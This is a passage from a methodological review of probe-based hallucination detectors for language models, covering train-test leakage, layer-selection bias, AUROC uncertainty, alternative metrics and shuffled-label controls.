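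| Data and model | Detector | AUROC, related items on both sides | AUROC, related items kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Qwen2.5-7B | HARP | 0.810 | 0.677 |
| NQ-Open, Qwen2.5-7B | LOTUS | 0.911 | 0.793 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | HARP | 0.881 | 0.825 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | LOTUS | 0.895 | 0.847 |
| ScientistQA, Llama | Neural-network probe | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| ScientistQA, Llama | Word removal | 0.917 | 0.908 |

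The NQ-Open gap may be larger than it would be in a typical study. Sharma and colleagues trained only on questions that the model got right at least once in ten tries, and put all the other questions in the test set. If their answer-level split also did this, as its nearly identical size suggests, then a question absent from training almost certainly had ten wrong answers. A detector could then score well just by flagging unfamiliar questions.

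The ScientistQA comparison has minor problems too. Tong and colleagues used cross-validation for the grouped split but single held-out sets for the random one, and they report the grouped score as 0.730 in the text and 0.765 in the table. But the neural-network probe's score fell by at least 0.13 with every model they list, which is hard to attribute to these problems.

All examples built from the same question should go on the same side of the train-test split. If the detector is supposed to work on new people or topics, the researcher should group by person or topic as well. Separate benchmarks can also share items. Most of HaluBench's items were copied from HaluEval, so training on one and testing on the other barely tests transfer.

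### When leakage lowers the score

When each question has exactly one true and one false answer, memorizing the question hurts a probe's accuracy. The two hidden states can be written as $q_i + \delta$ for the true answer and $q_i - \delta$ for the false one, where $q_i$ represents everything the two texts share. If $q_i$ is much larger than $\delta$ and only the true answer is in the training set, a probe that has memorized $q_i$ will label the false answer true.

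In a random 80/20 split, about 80% of test items have their partner in the training set. A probe that only memorized its training data would get all of these items wrong and half of the rest right, for an accuracy of about 10%.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, encountered this problem with NQ-Swap, which stores each example in two versions. Only one version has a passage that contradicts what the model has learned. A probe for telling the versions apart was 24.4% accurate when Yen split pairs between the training and test sets, and 56% accurate when both versions stayed in the same set. Accuracy far below chance is therefore a useful warning of split pairs. Aiersilan's 400-item datasets, which were split by class, probably had many split pairs, which would have lowered the probes' accuracy on TruthfulQA and HaluEval.

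### Picking the best layer

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B can read any of 32 layers. With three token positions and three random seeds, there are 288 candidate probes. Each candidate's test score differs from its true AUROC by chance, so the highest score is usually an overestimate.

If all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score among 30 exceeds the true value by about $2.0\,\sigma$ on average, and the best among 288 by nearly $2.9\,\sigma$. For a worthless probe tested on 40 hallucinations and 40 correct answers, $\sigma$ is about 0.065, so the best of 30 such probes would score about 0.63. Real layers encode much of the same information, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.

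Aiersilan reports the layer with the highest AUROC for each model and dataset, and estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02. Layer selection therefore can't explain scores above 0.9, though it can easily explain a difference of 0.01 between two kinds of probe.

Sharma and colleagues fixed their nine layers in advance for both models. For Llama on TruthfulQA, an earlier set of nine layers would have scored 2.2 points higher. Some of that difference may be a real advantage of the earlier layers, but measuring how much would require new questions.

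Nested validation allows a researcher to choose a layer without using the test data:

1. Set aside some of the questions as a test fold.
2. Split the remaining questions again, and use these inner folds to choose the layer, token position and penalty.
3. Retrain the chosen probe on all the remaining questions.
4. Score the test fold once.
5. Repeat with the other test folds and average the scores.

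The folds may choose different layers, so the result measures the whole procedure and not one particular layer.

When Lee and colleagues repeated their experiments with a stricter nested protocol, the scores changed by up to 0.010. They call the bias negligible, which is fair for an average of 0.952. But their method of averaging probes from five layers beats the best single layer by only 0.002, which is less than that change. It beats the middle layer, which needs no search and scores 0.941, by 0.013.

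### How uncertain an AUROC is

With 40 hallucinated and 40 correct answers, an AUROC averages over 1,600 pairs. That sounds like a lot, but every answer appears in 40 of them, so one unusual answer affects 40 comparisons at once. Taking the overlap into account gives the standard error:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_h-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_h\,n_c}.$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, and $n_h$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random hallucinations both outscore one correct answer, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one hallucination outscores two correct answers. Hanley and McNeil's approximation, which comes from radiology, estimates both from $A$ alone:

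$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For $A = 0.91$, this gives $Q_1 = 0.835$ and $Q_2 = 0.867$, and

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.082 + 39 \times 0.0068 + 39 \times 0.0390}{1600}} \approx 0.034 .$$

The 95% interval is about 0.91 ± 0.07. Treating the 1,600 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.007, almost five times too small.

| Answers of each kind | Standard error at AUROC 0.91 | 95% margin |
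|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.034 | ±0.07 |
| 100 | 0.021 | ±0.04 |
| 400 | 0.011 | ±0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | ±0.01 |

Many papers claim gains of one to three points, which a test with 80 answers can't establish. Comparing two detectors on the same answers helps, because an unusual answer tends to affect both scores. If both scores have standard error $\text{SE}$ and their errors have correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference is $\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. Even with $r = 0.8$, the margin of error on the difference for 80 answers is about ±0.04.

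These formulas assume independent answers. Ten answers to one question are not independent, so researchers should resample whole questions when they compute an interval. If answers to the same question have errors correlated at 0.5, 1,000 answers, ten to each of 100 questions, give about as much precision as $1000/(1 + 9 \times 0.5) \approx 182$ independent ones. The spread over random seeds can't replace an interval, because retraining a probe on the same split doesn't show how it would do on other questions.

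### When AUROC hides what matters

Two detectors with the same AUROC can suit different uses. Suppose one flags 60% of hallucinations and no correct answers, while another flags every hallucination and 40% of correct answers. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. The first is better for a chatbot that automatically blocks flagged answers, but a hospital that has people check each flagged answer might prefer the second. Anyone who knows what false alarm rate they can tolerate should compare how many hallucinations each detector catches at that rate.

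Small gains in AUROC can matter more than they seem when AUROC is already high. Lee and colleagues report that an increase from 0.941 to 0.954 cuts false alarms by 15–20% when the detector has to catch 90% of hallucinations.

When hallucinations are rare, a detector can have a good AUROC even if most of its flags are wrong. Precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of hallucinations flagged) are therefore more informative. In one test set in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), 265 of 10,985 tokens begin a hallucination.

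The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes precision over all thresholds. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive items, here 0.024, so an AUPRC means little unless the paper also reports that share. The share depends on which class counts as positive. Tong and colleagues count correct answers as positive, and in one of their test sets 686 of 849 answers are correct, so random scores would get an AUPRC of 0.81. If hallucinations were the positive class, random scores would get 0.19.

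The measures can move in opposite directions. Tong and colleagues trained their detector on ScientistQA answers from Mistral and applied it unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.850 and AUPRC from 0.844 to 0.942, but balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on correct answers and on hallucinated ones, fell from 0.739 to 0.679. The detector still ranked the answers well, but the old threshold of 0.5 was no longer a good cutoff.

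### Logistic regression against twelve complex probes

Most new detectors are more complicated than logistic regression, and Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that they don't need to be. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with answers supplied by three datasets: TruthfulQA (4,135 items), the dialogue part of HaluEval (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848), which contains conversations based on given facts. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights averaged 0.952 over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

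They compared it with twelve more complex designs. Some track how hidden states change from layer to layer, some translate the states into vocabulary scores, and others combine several layers. Eleven of them scored between 0.680 and 0.890 on the dataset they trained on. The twelfth has no such score because it only adapts a probe to another dataset. CLAP, a published method that learns how much attention to give each layer, scored 0.928, though it trained on two thirds of the data in each round instead of four fifths.

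Some of the complex designs may have scored lower because they were poorly tuned. One joins the hidden states of three layers, including the middle one, and applies the same kind of logistic regression, with the same penalty, as the probe on the middle layer alone. It scored 0.870, while the middle-layer probe scored 0.941. Adding layers shouldn't lower the score by seven points if the penalty suits the larger input. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they built the twelve designs to test hypotheses about geometry, not to compete with the best detectors.

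Their comparison with an ordinary neural network is more convincing. A network with 256 hidden units, reading the same layer, came within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations. Their version of SAPLMA, also a neural network, scored 0.919, so training details probably matter more than the classifier's architecture. A paper that proposes a complex probe should therefore include logistic regression with a tuned penalty as a baseline. With 200 or fewer labeled examples, a probe restricted to three dimensions did better than logistic regression on the full hidden state, so it is the better simple baseline at that size.

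The claim in the paper's title, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, has weaker support. Projecting hidden states onto the line between the two class averages gives an AUROC of 0.834, so this direction carries much of the signal. Removing this direction reduces detection to chance, but that result is almost guaranteed. After the removal, the two classes have the same average in every direction, so a linear probe has almost nothing to use. Applying a nonlinear classifier after the removal would be a better test.

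Leakage is also possible, because the 4,135 TruthfulQA items include about five answers per question. Lee and colleagues balanced the labels across folds but don't mention keeping all the answers to a question in the same fold. They did divide TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories, and the mean-shift directions in the two halves had a cosine of 0.849 (1 means identical), a similarity that memorized questions can't explain.

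The average cosine between different datasets was only 0.116. Lee and colleagues infer that the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination and that artifacts are not the main reason for the difference. But TruthfulQA's true answers tend to contain denials in all its categories, while those in the other datasets do not, and this would produce the same pattern.

They limit their conclusions to paired, supplied answers. Their direction fell to chance on Qwen's own answers, so the result doesn't show that logistic regression is also enough when the model writes the answers.

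### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A shuffled-label test assigns the labels to the items at random, then repeats the whole experiment. On average, no detector should beat 0.5 on held-out items. If the average over many shuffles is higher, the researcher has probably tested on training items or chosen the layer on the test set. A single shuffle isn't enough for a small test, because with 80 answers the score can easily be 0.40 or 0.60 by chance.

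Passing the shuffled-label test rules out less than people often assume. A split that leaks questions still passes, because shuffling gives each answer its own random label and recognizing a question from training no longer helps. A dataset whose false answers have telltale wording also passes. The test also misses features that contain the answer key, because the shuffled labels no longer match it. Orgad and colleagues located exact answers by searching for the reference answer, which could leak labels in this way. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) therefore adds a separate check to its shuffled-label test. Corrupting the field that holds the correct answer left the detector's features unchanged, so they can't have come from that field.

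Control tasks keep some structure in the random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for probes that predict linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

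*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task is an odd comparison for a real linguistic task because the best possible model for a control task is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. A hidden state also encodes the identity of its word, which makes the random labels easier to learn.

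For hallucination detectors, this is an advantage, since the point is to find out whether a probe can recognize the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this type for a different problem, in which a state's position in a chain of reasoning could give away its label. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. Replacing "position" with "question" gives two useful tests for generated answers:

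| Random labels | An AUROC above 0.5 shows |
|---|---|
| A separate label for each answer | testing on training items, or selection on the test set |
| One label for all answers to a question | leakage of questions between training and test |
| Real labels, shuffled within each question | use of the question's difficulty |

Lee and colleagues describe their shuffled-label test, which gave 0.500, as a selectivity control in the style of Hewitt and Liang. The test corresponds to the top row of the table, so it doesn't address the concern about TruthfulQA having several answers to the same question.

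A probe applied to data it didn't train on should also be compared with random directions. Yen trained a probe on NQ-Swap and applied it to 170 claims that Qwen2.5-7B had extracted from biographies with an altered year. The model had restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. At the last layer the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98, but random directions there ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 even after excluding the most extreme 5%, so a probe could have scored 0.90 by chance. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them.
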